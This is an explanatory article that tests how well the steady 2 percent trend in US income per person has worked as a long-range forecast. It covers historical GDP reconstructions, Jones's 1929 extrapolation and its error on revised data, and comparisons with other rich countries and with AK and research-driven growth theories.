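# The steady two percent growth of income per person and its value for long-range forecasting

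## What the two percent trend is and how it becomes a forecast

The two percent trend is the long-run growth of average income in the United States, which has been about 2 percent a year, after inflation, since around 1870. Growth was faster in some decades and slower in others, but income has stayed close to a path of constant percentage growth through the Depression, two world wars and the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. Economists treat that steadiness as one of the basic facts a theory of growth has to explain. Forecasters extend the path to predict income in 2050 or 2125. People are again debating how far to trust such forecasts, because some researchers expect artificial intelligence to make growth explosive, which in that debate means world output growing by more than 30 percent a year. The long steady record is the most obvious evidence against them.

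### Output per person, output per hour and the frontier

Average income here means gross domestic product (GDP) per person. MeasuringWorth's *What Was the U.S. GDP Then?* defines GDP as the market value of all the final goods and services a country produces in a given period. Flour sold to a baker is not counted separately, because the price of the bread already includes it. Comparing incomes across years also requires adjusting for inflation. Before that adjustment, US GDP per person was $858 in 1929, according to *Gross domestic product per capita* from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the US agency that compiles the national accounts. It was $85,810 in 2024, according to the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for United States*. That is a hundredfold rise, but real GDP per person, which values every year's output at the prices of a single base year, rose only about sevenfold.

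Labour productivity is output per hour worked, and an identity links it to GDP per person:

$$\frac{\text{output}}{\text{person}} = \frac{\text{output}}{\text{hour}} \times \frac{\text{hours}}{\text{person}}$$

The growth rate on the left is roughly the sum of the growth rates of the two terms on the right. If output per hour rises by 2.5 percent in a year while hours per person fall by 0.5 percent, GDP per person rises by about 2 percent. GDP per person can also rise for a while because more people take jobs, even if output per hour stays the same. In *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, Jones (2023) estimates that a rising share of the population in work supplied 0.2 percentage points of America's 2 percent annual growth since the 1950s.

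Output per hour can rise because workers have more machinery, or because they know how to do more with the machinery they have. Total factor productivity (TFP) is an attempt to measure the second kind of gain. TFP growth is usually calculated as output growth minus the growth of capital and the growth of labour, each weighted by its share of national income. Jones (2015), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, finds that output per hour in American private business grew by 2.5 percent a year from 1948 to 2013 and attributes 2.0 percentage points of that to TFP. His figure is higher than the usual calculation would give because he counts the extra investment that better technology brings about as part of TFP. If capital's share of income is a third, 1 percent a year on the usual definition becomes 1.5 percent on his. TFP rates from different papers often disagree only because their definitions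 differ in this way.

The United States gets so much attention because for the past century it has been at the frontier, meaning among the richest countries of its time. A poor country can grow much faster than 2 percent by adopting methods already developed elsewhere, while countries at the frontier have to wait for new ones. Notes to the Maddison Project's historical income data, which Our World in Data reproduces, suggest that American income may have trailed Britain's until about 1870 and was 26 percent higher by 1907–09. In the first few decades of the line, the United States could therefore still adopt methods from a richer country. Choosing it today also involves some hindsight, because nobody in 1870 could be sure that it would take the lead.

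### Compounding and the logarithmic scale

If income starts at $y_0$ and grows at a constant rate $g$, then after $t$ years it is

$$y_t = y_0(1+g)^t, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \log y_t = \log y_0 + t\,\log(1+g).$$

The second expression is a straight line in $t$, and the growth rate determines its slope. On an ordinary chart the same path curves upward ever more steeply, because 2 percent of $3,000 is $60 and 2 percent of $50,000 is $1,000. On a logarithmic scale equal ratios have equal height, so the step from $4,000 to $8,000 is as tall as the step from $32,000 to $64,000. The economist Timothy Taylor, on the blog Conversable Economist, calls the fit of the 2 percent line on such a chart remarkable, and suggests that anyone predicting a resurgence or a collapse of growth should take it seriously.

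The scale does flatter the fit, though. A chart running from $2,000 to $64,000 covers five doublings, so an income 20 percent above the line sits only about a twentieth of the chart's height away from it. At today's incomes that small gap is worth more than $13,000 a person. (Whether the data really prefer a constant percentage to additive growth, a fixed dollar amount each year, is a separate dispute.)

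A quantity growing at $g$ percent a year doubles in roughly $70/g$ years, or 35 years at 2 percent. Over a century, growth rates that all look modest lead to very different incomes. The last column below starts from the 2025 figure of $67,946 in the World Bank's *Constant GDP per capita for the United States*.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Multiple after 50 years | Multiple after 100 years | Income per person in 2125 |
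|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 70 | 1.6 | 2.7 | $184,000 |
| 1.5% | 47 | 2.1 | 4.4 | $301,000 |
| 2.0% | 35 | 2.7 | 7.2 | $492,000 |
| 2.5% | 28 | 3.4 | 11.8 | $803,000 |
| 3.0% | 23 | 4.4 | 19.2 | $1,306,000 |

If a forecaster predicts that income per person will grow 2 percent a year and it grows 1.5 percent instead, income after ten years will be about 5 percent below the forecast. An ordinary recession could produce a gap of that size, and a boom could hide it. After a hundred years, income will be 39 percent below the forecast.

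### The American figures since 1870

The series in Jones's 2015 paper rises nearly 17-fold, from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 by 2014, in 2009 dollars. Growth averaged 1.76 percent from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23 percent from 1929 to 2007, so the constant 2 percent is an average of a slower period and a faster one. The Depression is the one big departure from the trend. Jones puts the fall in GDP per person at nearly 20 percent in four years, which is too low. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Gross Domestic Product* shows total output falling 26 percent between 1929 and 1933, and because the population was growing, output per person fell even more. Jones is right that income was passing its old peak by 1939.

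More recent figures have stayed near the trend. The World Bank series grew by an average of 2.0 percent a year from 1960, when it stood at $18,899, to 2025. After the pandemic's fall and rebound, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real gross domestic product per capita* grew by 1.9 percent in 2022, 2.0 in 2023 and 1.9 in 2024. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 1.8 percent above a year earlier, according to the Bureau's late October estimate. A month later, the Bureau's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* raised that quarter's growth in total GDP from 3.4 to 4.3 percent at an annual rate, which should bring the yearly figure per person to about 2.0. The 4.3 percent is not comparable with the trend because it includes population growth and gives the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a year.

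Official figures go back only to 1929, and all earlier figures are reconstructions. Samuel Blodget tried to estimate national income as early as 1806, and several others followed in the nineteenth century, but the modern estimates build on the work of Simon Kuznets, who took charge of a study of national income that the Senate had requested from the Department of Commerce in 1932. Kuznets and two former students, Robert Gallman and John Kendrick, later extended the estimates back into the nineteenth century (Rhode and Sutch, *Estimates of National Product Before 1929*). The federal censuses of agriculture and manufacturing provided solid benchmarks for 1869, 1879, 1889 and so on, and the estimators filled in the years between from partial records. In one of the current reconstructions, *Sources and Techniques Used in the Construction of Annual GDP, 1790-1928*, Williamson assumes that farm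 output and the value of housing grew at constant rates from each benchmark to the next. A smooth run of years in the 1880s may therefore partly reflect the method of estimation rather than steady growth.

Gallman never published his annual numbers because he worried they would be misused. Rhode (2002) published them in *Gallman's Annual Output Series for the United States, 1834-1909* and asked users to attach a warning: "These data were not constructed for analysis as annual series." Economists have used them that way anyway, and have argued at length about how severe the early booms and slumps were. Romer (1989), in *The Prewar Business Cycle Reconsidered*, argues that the traditional estimates exaggerate the cycles because they assume that total output moved one for one with the output of physical commodities. Balke and Gordon (1989), in *The Estimation of Prewar Gross National Product*,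 added direct measures of transport, communications and construction and found that output was about as volatile on average as in the older series.

This dispute hardly affects a trend line through many decades, since it concerns the years between benchmarks. Changes to the benchmarks matter more. Gallman substantially raised the estimate for 1869, which lowered growth over the 1870s and 1880s compared with Kuznets's version, so the slope of the earliest part of the line depends partly on Gallman's judgement. Agreement between modern series is also weaker confirmation than it seems. For the years before 1929, Jones used one compilation in 2015 and another in 2023, but Rhode and Sutch trace all existing estimates to the same three researchers.

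GDP also has gaps. It doesn't subtract the wearing out of machines and buildings or the depletion of natural resources. It leaves out unpaid housework and barely counts free online services. Average GDP per person can also rise while most people gain little. An omission affects the growth rate, though, only if its size relative to GDP changes. When Kendrick moved Kuznets's estimates onto the official definitions, which treat government services differently, the estimates became a fairly steady 3 to 4 percent higher throughout 1869–1908, and their growth rate barely changed.

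### From a fact to a forecast

Steady growth became something for theory to explain when Nicholas Kaldor (1961), in *Capital Accumulation and Economic Growth*, put it first in a list of "stylised facts", broad regularities that a model should reproduce even if no single year fits them exactly. In the wording that Smith (2019) quotes, output and labour productivity grow "at a steady trend rate", with no recorded tendency for productivity growth to fall. Kaldor's claim was about productivity, not income per person, and the two can grow at different rates when hours worked change. The list also includes a stable ratio of capital to output and stable shares of income for capital and labour. Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2019), in *Growth and the Kaldor Facts*, still describe these regularities as a constraint on the choice of models.

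Jones and Romer (2010) write in *The New Kaldor Facts* that the standard growth model of the 1950s and 1960s captures Kaldor's first five facts so well that nobody debates them any more. But the model produces steady long-run growth because economists assume a steady rate of technological progress rather than explaining it, so a long-range forecast from the model is still an extrapolation. Later theories try to explain where progress comes from, but their designers also knew that growth had been steady, so the theories' ability to reproduce the trend is not independent evidence that it will continue.

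Trend extrapolation fits a constant growth rate to past data and extends it, with no account of causes. A structural forecast derives future growth from a theory of what produces it. Jones presents both in his 2023 paper. He first calls the 2 percent projection a simple forecast that "has worked out very well historically", then breaks the 2 percent into its sources using semi-endogenous growth theory, in which growth comes from new ideas and so, in the long run, from growth in the number of people looking for them. By this accounting, rising education has contributed about 0.5 percentage points a year since the 1950s, because workers gained a little under one year of schooling per decade and each year of schooling adds roughly 6 percent to productivity. A growing share of effort going into research added 0.7 points, better use of people's talents 0.3, and more people in work 0.2. Only the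 remaining 0.3 comes from population growth.

Schooling and the research share cannot rise forever, so Jones concludes that the lasting part of American growth may be something like 0.3 percent a year. Over a century, that rate raises income by 35 percent, compared with a sevenfold rise at 2 percent, though Jones drew both rates from the same history. He does not say when the temporary forces will run out, and he lists others that could offset the slowdown, including more researchers in China and India and AI that takes over part of the search for ideas. Because he gives no date for growth to fall to 0.3 percent, no single decade of data could refute the claim that it is heading there.

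An extrapolation is easier to prove wrong if the forecaster states the years used for the fit, the starting point, the target year and the error allowed. The starting point matters because it can make a forecast wrong even when the growth rate is reasonable. *US Real GDP Per Capita*, a compilation of the official figures, lists a low of about $6,970 in 1933. Growth of 2 percent a year from there gives about $44,000 for 2026, when the actual figure was about $71,800. The forecast is far too low because income in 1933 was well below the trend line and later returned to it. Extending the trend line itself would have avoided the mistake, but that works only when a departure from the line is temporary. After a trend break, a lasting change in the average growth rate, the old line gets further from the actual figures each year. In the early years, nobody can reliably tell a trend break from a temporary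 departure.

A structural forecast can fail in more ways than an extrapolation, because the cause has to move as predicted and growth has to respond to it as the theory requires. If the number of researchers stops growing and income still grows at 2 percent for generations, that would be strong evidence against semi-endogenous theory. If the number unexpectedly soars and growth rises with it, the error is in the predicted input rather than the theory. A structural forecast also has to be more accurate than the extrapolation over the same years. Otherwise the theory may still explain the past well, but using it has not improved the forecast.

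The record since 1870 covers seven separate twenty-year forecasts but only one complete century, so it provides much more evidence about the shorter horizon. A proper test fits the line only to data up to an early year, such as 1929, and compares the extended line with income in the decades that followed. A line fitted to the whole series, as in Jones's charts, is not a forecast, because the fit has already used the years it appears to predict.

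## A line fitted to 1880–1929 and extended to the present

In *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, Jones (1995) imagined an economist in 1929 who fits a straight line to the logarithm of US GDP per person for 1880–1929 and extends it to forecast its 1987 level. The forecast is about 5 percent too high, an error of less than three years' growth, even though the Depression and the Second World War came in between.

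The forecast was slightly high because growth slowed from 1.81 percent a year in 1880–1929 to 1.75 percent in 1929–1987. From 1950 to 1987, a period that excludes the Depression and the Second World War, growth was 1.91 percent. Jones got the idea for the forecast from the economist David Weil, who credited it to Lawrence Summers. Jones wanted to know whether anything since 1880 had permanently raised American growth, because several theories of the time implied that something should have.

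No economist in 1929 had these data, which researchers reconstructed only later. Jones grants his imaginary forecaster "miraculous access" to them. The exercise therefore measures how steady growth turned out to be, but it is little evidence of how well anyone at the time could have predicted it. Jones also chose the country and the years for the fit knowing what had happened afterwards.

### What the four tests can detect

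A line can end near the right place by luck if fast and slow periods cancel out, so Jones also ran four statistical tests on the yearly growth rates from 1880 to 1987.

One way to test for a gradual drift is to fit a line to the growth rates themselves. The estimated drift is +0.013 percentage points per decade, which is practically zero. But the 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of values that the data do not rule out, runs from −0.25 to +0.28 points per decade. A drift at the upper end would have added three percentage points to the growth rate over the whole period.

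The augmented Dickey–Fuller test checks whether changes in the growth rate are permanent, in which case the persistence coefficient would be 1. Jones estimates 0.246, so roughly a quarter of any departure from average growth remains after one year and about 6 percent after two. The test statistic is −7.98, far beyond the −3.51 needed to reject permanent changes at the 1 percent level. This is the most decisive of the four results, but it applies to the growth rate and not the level of income. If growth is three points below average for one year and then returns to average, income stays about 3 percent below its old path unless growth later runs above average. Income can therefore move far from any trend line even if the average growth rate is constant.

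Jones also searched the years from 1896 to 1970 for the date at which a single jump in average growth would best fit the data. The best date is 1933, with a jump of 1.6 percentage points. The test statistic is 2.14, but even a lenient 15 percent significance level requires 6.17. Because 1933 was the bottom of the Depression, the later period includes the whole recovery, which raises its average growth. Still, a jump of 1.6 points would nearly double the growth rate, and the test could not distinguish it from ordinary variation.

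The simplest test compares average growth in 1880–1929 with average growth in 1950–1987. The difference is about 0.1 percentage points, but the 95 percent interval runs from −1.69 to +1.88. Jones admits that this imprecision qualifies his results. Growth averaged 1.81 percent in the earlier period, so by this interval the underlying rate after 1950 could have been anything from about 0.1 to 3.7 percent. Over 37 years, the lower rate would raise income by less than 5 percent and the higher one would almost quadruple it. The tests found no change in growth, but they could easily have missed a large one.

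The interval may be too wide, though, because the calculation treats each year's growth as independent of earlier years. If income tends to return to a line after a boom or a slump, good and bad years partly cancel, and an average over several decades is more precise than the calculation implies. Ben-David and Papell (1994), in *The Great Wars, the Great Crash, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, tested whether income returns to a line in 16 countries, mostly with data from 1870 to 1989. When they allowed no break in the line, they could reject the hypothesis of permanent shocks to income only for the United States, at the 5 percent level but not the 1 percent level. This result moderately supports trusting the American line more than Jones's interval suggests, and it is a first sign that the United States is not typical.

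### The error with later data

Jones used estimates that the economic historian Angus Maddison published in 1982 and 1989. Maddison later revised them, and Social Democracy 21st Century's *US Real Per Capita GDP from 1870–2001* (2012) reproduces the revised figures year by year. The revisions hardly change growth before 1929, but they raise the rate for 1929–1987 from 1.75 to 2.0 percent. A line fitted to the revised figures for 1880–1929 reaches about $18,600 in 1987 (in 1990 dollars), while actual income was $21,788. The forecast is therefore about 14 percent too low, whereas with the older figures it was 5 percent too high.

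Other researchers had already seen signs of a change. Cheung (1994) plotted income in seven large economies using the same Maddison volumes as Jones, and thought each economy, including the United States, might have had a lasting change in its growth path. Ben-David and Papell used Maddison's 1991 figures and estimated the date of a break from the data. For the United States they found a break in 1929, with steady growth of 1.67 percent before it and 2.09 percent after.

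Whether growth appears to have risen also depends on where one divides the record. The series in *The Facts of Economic Growth* shows growth rising by about half a percentage point when Jones divides it at 1929, but barely changing when he divides it at 1950, from 2.06 percent in 1900–1950 to 2.16 percent in 1950–2007. The results differ because, despite the Depression, income was well above the 1880–1929 trend line by 1950, and a division at 1950 counts that gain in the earlier period.

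To bring the forecast up to date, one can join Maddison's early figures to the official series at 1929, as Jones did in *The Facts of Economic Growth*. The Bureau of Economic Analysis puts output in 1929 at $1,191 billion in 2017 dollars, or about $9,800 per person for a population of about 122 million. *US Real GDP Per Capita* gives about $71,800 for 2026, which is 7.3 times as much. The line fitted to 1880–1929 predicts only 5.3 times the 1929 level, or about $52,000, which is 27 percent too low after 97 years.

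Here too, the result depends on the choice of data. With Maddison's figures until 1960 and the World Bank series after that, the line is only 11 percent too low in 2024. Nearly all of the difference comes from 1929 to 1960, when Maddison's series grows more slowly than the official one. In his figures, income in 1939 is still 5 percent below its 1929 level, while in the official figures it is already above it. The official series is better for comparison with today's income, so 27 percent is the better estimate of the error.

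The 27 percent error is much larger than Jones's 5 percent, but it amounts to underestimating growth by only about 0.3 percentage points a year. Even so, the forecast of income per person is almost $20,000 a year too low. Jones's very small error depended on the data available to him, but the broader finding, that growth was within a few tenths of a point of its earlier rate, still holds in the revised data.

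### Other years for the fit

Jones's forecaster uses data only up to 1929, just before the largest disturbances in the record. The table below shows how forecasts based on other choices compare with actual income in 1987, using Maddison's revised figures. The fitted lines use every year in the period and minimise the squared distances from the data. The other forecasts extend the average growth rate between the first and last years.

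| Years used | Growth of fitted line | Error in 1987 | Growth from first to last year | Error in 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–1929 | 1.75% | −15% | 1.77% | −12% |
| 1880–1929 | 1.76% | −14% | 1.80% | −11% |
| 1900–1929 | 1.50% | −28% | 1.82% | −10% |
| 1880–1933 | 1.55% | −29% | 0.96% | −63% |
| 1880–1944 | 1.59% | −27% | 2.30% | +50% |

Forecasting from a line drawn through only two years is unreliable when the last one is unusual. A forecast made this way in 1933 would have put income per person in 1987 at about $8,000, and one made in 1944, at the height of war production, at nearly $33,000. Lines fitted to every year in the same two periods give forecasts within about $500 of each other, because a few extreme years at the end barely change the slope of a line fitted to more than fifty.

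A forecaster in the middle of the Depression or the Second World War had much less reason to trust the fitted line than someone looking at the finished chart. In 1933 the line stood at about $6,700 and actual income per person was under $4,800, so the forecaster had to assume that the economy would close a 40 percent gap and then grow as before. In 1944 actual income was more than 50 percent above the line, and the forecaster had to assume that most of this excess would disappear. Both assumptions turned out roughly right. Income fell by 28 percent between 1944 and 1947 alone.

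A less drastic change to the fitting period raises the error almost as much. Starting the fit in 1900 instead of 1880, while still ending it in 1929, doubles the error from 14 to 28 percent. Income grew quickly in the late 1890s and more slowly from about 1906 to the early 1920s, so the shorter fit gives more weight to the slow years. A forecaster would have had no obvious reason to avoid starting in 1900.

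All five fitted lines end too low, because growth after the Second World War was faster than before 1929. Forecasts based on the early post-war decades end too high. An unsigned note, *The 2% per capita growth rule*, fits lines to official data from 1947 up to several different years. The line fitted through 1980, extended some forty years, gives an economy about a quarter larger than the actual one. The note suggests that people may have settled on the 2 percent rule around 1990, after a period in which it happened to fit, and then explained away the earlier departures. This suggestion has some merit, but a line fitted to 33 unusually prosperous years is a weak test of a rule about the very long run. Jones's 50 years are a better test, but still a short one given how much growth varies between decades.

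The two percent figure depends partly on the starting date. The blog Nintil gives average American growth as 1.95 percent since 1870 but 1.76 percent since 1800. Over a century, the first rate multiplies income by 6.9 and the second by 5.7. Starting in 1870 is defensible, since the earlier data are poorer and the economy was very different, but it also gives a rate closer to 2 percent.

### Whether the United States was chosen in hindsight

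If enough countries have long income records, some of the records will look like straight lines by chance, and economists may have built a rule around one of these. The best check is to look at other countries. Jones compared average growth in 1900–1929 with average growth in 1950–1987 for 14 rich countries. The last column of the table below shows roughly how far a forecast for 1987 would have fallen short if it had started from a country's actual 1950 income and assumed growth at the earlier rate.

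| Country | Rise in growth, percentage points | Significant at | Forecast shortfall in 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 4.0 | 1% | 77% |
| Austria | 3.0 | 5% | 67% |
| Germany | 2.2 | 10% | 56% |
| Italy | 2.2 | 5% | 55% |
| Australia | 1.8 | 1% | 49% |
| Finland | 1.8 | no | 49% |
| Belgium | 1.7 | no | 47% |
| United Kingdom | 1.6 | 10% | 45% |
| France | 1.5 | no | 42% |
| Norway | 1.3 | no | 38% |
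| Sweden | 1.2 | no | 36% |
| Netherlands | 1.0 | no | 31% |
| Denmark | 0.8 | no | 25% |
| Canada | 0.6 | no | 20% |
| United States (from 1880) | 0.1 | no | 3% |

Growth rose in all 14 countries in the table, and it rose least in the United States. Only six of the increases are statistically significant, but forecasts could miss badly even where the increase was not. Belgium's increase is not significant, yet a forecast for Belgium would have fallen short of its 1987 income by almost half. On Maddison's revised figures, the American shortfall would be about 15 percent instead of 3, which makes the United States look less exceptional next to Canada. American income would still be much easier to forecast than income in most of the other countries.

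Ben-David and Papell made a similar comparison by finding the most likely break in each country's record and extending the earlier path beyond it. In 13 of their 16 countries, income regained the old path and then kept rising well above it. Only the United States and Canada returned to the old path and stayed near it. Swiss income jumped to a higher level in 1944. Papell and Prodan (2014), in *Long run time series tests of constant steady-state growth*, reached much the same result with over 139 years of data. They found an unchanged trend only in the United States and Canada. In three other rich countries, the level of income changed lastingly but its growth rate did not. In seven rich countries and four Asian ones, the growth rate changed lastingly.

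Sobreira, Nunes and Rodrigues (2013) studied 23 countries from 1870 to 2008 in *Characterizing economic growth paths based on new structural change tests* and found a less lopsided count. Their method works whether or not shocks to income are permanent, so they did not have to settle that question first. They put nine countries in the constant-trend group, which allows temporary departures if income returns to the original line. Besides the United States and Canada, the group contains Australia, Austria, Chile, Germany, New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland. In another six countries, the level of income shifted but growth returned to its old rate. In the remaining eight, including Britain, the growth rate changed.

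Three of those nine countries, Australia, Austria and Germany, are among the six for which Jones found a significant rise in growth. The results differ partly because Sobreira and colleagues have two more decades of data, in which growth in Austria and Germany could slow again. But they also assign a country to the constant-trend group when they find no significant break, and they warn against treating this as proof that no break occurred. Because growth was so variable before 1950, their test can miss changes, just as Jones's tests can.

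So the charge of hindsight is partly right. A forecaster who drew lines for all the rich countries in 1929 would have been badly wrong about most of them, and rich economies do not generally share the steadiness of the American line. However, someone in 1929 had good reason to single out the United States without knowing the future, because it was already the richest large economy. The notes to Maddison's data in Our World in Data's *GDP per capita* put American income level with Britain's around 1880, and it was well ahead before the First World War. Choosing the United States in 1929 therefore required much less hindsight than choosing it in 1870 would have.

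### Recovery, catch-up and the frontier

Defenders of the trend usually argue that it describes growth at the frontier, and that most of the other countries were recovering or catching up after 1945. Jones points out that, apart from Australia, all six countries with significant rises had suffered severely in the war. Machinery and buildings were scarce, so each new one added a great deal to output, and American aid under the Marshall Plan helped to pay for them. Countries behind the frontier could also adopt American methods. Growth from either source should be fast at first and then fade as the country recovers or catches up.

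Between 1950 and 1988, growth fell by about 1.8 percentage points per decade in Japan, 1.5 in Germany, 1.1 in Austria, and 0.9 in both Italy and France. Britain's estimated trend is almost exactly flat, and Australia's decline of 0.1 points per decade is well within the margin of error. Growth in both countries rose after the war and stayed higher for nearly forty years, which does not look like a temporary recovery.

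Ben-David and Papell tested the recovery explanation by measuring growth only after each country had regained its old path. If the fast growth had come only from recovery, it should then have returned to the old rate. Instead it averaged 2.95 percent a year, about double the old rate of 1.43 percent. Growth rose from 1.50 to 2.66 percent in Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars, and from 0.53 to 2.07 percent in Australia. They suggest an explanation from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that great upheavals break the power of entrenched interest groups and so let an economy use its resources better. In their data, the countries with the largest falls in income did tend to have the largest later increases in growth.

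This evidence counts against repair of war damage as the whole explanation, but not against catch-up. A country can be back on its pre-war path and still be far behind the United States, with many methods left to copy. The data also end in 1989, before several of these countries had finished slowing down. Ben-David, Lumsdaine and Papell (2001), in *Unit Roots, Postwar Slowdowns and Long-Run Growth*, allowed each country a second break and found that about half slowed after it. Most countries, including most of those that slowed, were still growing faster than before their first break. Telling catch-up from a lasting improvement would require comparing each country's growth with its remaining distance from the frontier, but these tests analyze each country's record separately.

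Britain is the hardest case for the frontier defence, because in 1870 it was the obvious choice for anyone forecasting the income of a leading economy. Ben-David and Papell estimate that its income per person grew by about 1.1 percent a year before 1918. Income fell sharply after the First World War, regained its old path around 1940, and then grew by 1.73 percent a year until 1989. At those rates, extending the old line to 1989 gives a figure roughly 27 percent too low. The same calculation for the United States, with growth of 1.69 percent before and 1.90 percent after, gives an error of about 10 percent. Among the countries with two breaks, Britain is also the only one for which Sobreira and colleagues could reject the hypothesis that growth was the same before the first break and after the second.

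Catch-up can explain Britain's faster growth, since by then it was well behind the United States, but a forecaster in 1870 would have had to foresee that Britain would lose the lead. Applying the forecast to the frontier, whichever country that turned out to be, would not have helped either. A century of growth at Britain's early rate would have tripled income, while American income rose sixfold between 1870 and 1970. Growth of 2 percent fits the frontier reasonably well after the United States took the lead, but Britain, the leader in 1870, was growing at little more than half that rate.

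In Argentina, by contrast, a line drawn on the eve of the First World War would have ended far above actual income. The country was then one of the richer in the world, after decades of rapid growth. None of the samples used by Jones, Ben-David and Papell, or Sobreira and colleagues includes it. Jones used only countries that were already advanced when he wrote, because he thought industrialisation was probably a different process from growth in rich economies. That makes sense for testing theories of growth at the frontier, but it leaves out countries that once seemed likely to stay rich and did not. A forecaster in 1913 could not have left Argentina out on those grounds. This selection is one reason every forecast in the table of 15 countries is too low.

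## Growth theories that predicted faster growth

Jones used the 1929 forecast as evidence against the growth theories that were popular when he wrote. Those theories implied that a lasting rise in investment, schooling, trade or research would bring a lasting rise in growth. All four rose in many rich countries after 1950. A forecaster who believed the theories and knew about these increases in advance would have predicted faster growth for the United States, and would have been less accurate than someone who just extended the past trend.

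### Capital and research as engines of growth

Robert Solow's 1956 model, the standard one until the 1980s, assumes diminishing returns to capital, meaning that each machine added to the same workforce increases output by less than the one before. A country that starts to invest more grows faster for a while and ends up richer, but its growth then falls back to the rate of technological progress, which the model takes as given.

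AK models, which Paul Romer, Sergio Rebelo and others developed in the late 1980s, drop diminishing returns. They count skills and know-how as capital alongside machines and buildings, and assume that doubling all of it doubles output:

$$Y = AK$$

Here $K$ is capital and $A$ is a constant, the output from each unit of capital. If a country invests a share $i$ of its output and a share $\delta$ of its capital wears out each year, capital grows by $iY - \delta K$. Dividing by $K$ gives capital's growth rate, which is also the growth rate of output because the two move in proportion:

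$$g = iA - \delta$$

Suppose capital is worth three years' output, so that $A$ is a third, and 5 percent of the capital wears out each year. A country that invests 21 percent of its output then grows by 2 percent a year. If it invests 24 percent, it grows by 3 percent a year for as long as it keeps investing that much.

A second family of theories explains growth by research. Romer published the first of these models in 1990, and Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, and then Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, soon followed with their own. They start from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once. A million workers need a million computers, but one spreadsheet program will do for all of them. Jones reduces the models to two equations:

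$$Y = K^{1-\alpha}(A L_Y)^{\alpha}, \qquad \frac{\dot A}{A} = \theta L_A$$

In these equations $A$ is the stock of knowledge, $\dot A$ is its yearly increase, $L_Y$ is the number of workers who produce goods and $L_A$ is the number of researchers. In the long run, income per person grows at the same rate as knowledge, so its growth rate is $\theta L_A$. If the number of researchers doubles, the growth rate doubles too, because each researcher adds the same percentage to knowledge however much people already know. A government could therefore raise growth permanently by subsidising research, and a bigger population would also raise it.

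### What happened to the causes

If a factor has a permanent effect on growth and growth has not changed, either the factor has not changed much or other factors have offset it. Jones applied this test to the years after 1950. The average American adult had 9.3 years of education in 1950 and 12.6 in 1986. Trade barriers fell across the rich world. Investment also rose in most countries, especially in equipment, which other research had linked most closely to growth. The table gives investment as a percentage of GDP in the five countries that Jones compares. The last column applies the AK equation to total investment, again assuming that capital is worth three years' output.

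| Country | Total, 1950–54 | Total, 1985–88 | Equipment, 1950–54 | Equipment, 1985–88 | Change in growth by AK equation, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 18.4 | 23.7 | 4.3 | 8.0 | +1.8 |
| Germany | 26.1 | 23.6 | 4.8 | 8.1 | −0.8 |
| Japan | 16.1 | 29.6 | 3.4 | 9.8 | +4.5 |
| United Kingdom | 12.1 | 18.8 | 4.8 | 7.5 | +2.2 |
| United States | 16.5 | 18.1 | 4.4 | 7.2 | +0.5 |

Growth slowed in Japan and France over these years, but they are poor tests because both were also recovering and catching up. In Britain, a better test, investment rose by more than half while the growth rate stayed almost the same. The AK equation fits the United States less badly than Jones concluded. Total investment there rose so little that the equation predicts a gain in growth of only half a percentage point by the late 1980s. If the gain had come gradually, income would have ended about 10 percent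 above a constant-growth path. Growth varies so much from year to year that nobody could rule out a change that small. Jones's case against AK models in the United States therefore depends on treating equipment as the investment that matters.

Jones also used yearly data from 15 countries to estimate how long higher investment affects growth. He first tested for a permanent effect and found no sign of one, so he then assumed that the effect was temporary and estimated its length. When investment rises by one percent of GDP and stays there, growth is about 0.8 percentage points higher in the first year, and almost none of the effect remains after six years. Output ends up about 1 percent higher. With capital worth three years' output, the AK equation implies that output would be 14 percent higher after forty years. Booms raise investment and growth together, which probably inflates the first-year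 estimate, and allowing for this makes the estimated effect last slightly longer. Jones concludes that investment affects growth for at most eight to ten years. Because he had already assumed that the effect was temporary, this estimate is not further evidence against a permanent one.

The research-based models did far worse. The number of American scientists and engineers doing research rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s. If growth had started at 1.9 percent and risen in proportion to their number, it would have passed 9 percent, and income in 1987 would have been nearly three times its actual level. TFP growth, which the models tie directly to the number of researchers, showed no clear trend in the United States or Germany and fell in France and Japan. Jones argues that combining the four countries' research staff, which may be a better measure because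 ideas cross borders, would not help the models, since research staff grew in all four.

Data from the years since Romer's 1990 paper provide a test of its model. The growth rates in Jones's *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022) imply that American research employment roughly doubled between 1990 and 2018. Under Romer's model, TFP growth in private business should have doubled as well. Figures Jones gave in 2023 show that it fell instead, from 1.1 percent a year in 1990–2003 to 0.6 percent afterwards.

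### McGrattan's defence of AK models

Ellen McGrattan answered Jones in 1998 with *A Defense of AK Growth Models*. She used longer records and more countries, and averaged the data over several years at a time. She found that countries that invested more on average also grew faster, and argued that Jones had rejected the theory because of short-lived departures from a relationship that holds in the long run. Her complaint is reasonable, because AK models are about the long run and Jones's investment data cover less than forty years.

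Others who used longer records also found Jones's rejection of AK models too strong. Li (2002), in *Is the AK model still alive?*, examined 24 rich countries for 1950–92 and five for 1870–1987, and concluded that investment, broadly measured, raises long-run growth. Cunado, Gil-Alana and Pérez de Gracia (2009), in *AK growth models*, studied Canada, Japan, Britain and the United States from the late nineteenth century to 2002. Jones's tests treat shocks as either permanent or fairly quick to fade, but this study allowed their effects to fade very slowly. It found clear evidence against AK models only in Britain. But Romero-Avila (2006), in *Can the AK Model Be Rescued?*, applied more powerful versions of Jones's tests to 26 countries for 1950–92 and found no broad support for the models.

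Other theories can also explain McGrattan's evidence. Good institutions could encourage both investment and growth, or fast growth could lead firms to invest. In Solow's model, a country that raises its investment rate also grows faster until it reaches its new level of income, which can take years. Ejarque and Reis (2003), in *The Poverty of Linear Nations*, point out that averaging over several years hides the movements that would distinguish AK models from models with this kind of adjustment. When they fitted an AK model to data for 24 countries, it passed a first simple test but was largely inconsistent with the data.

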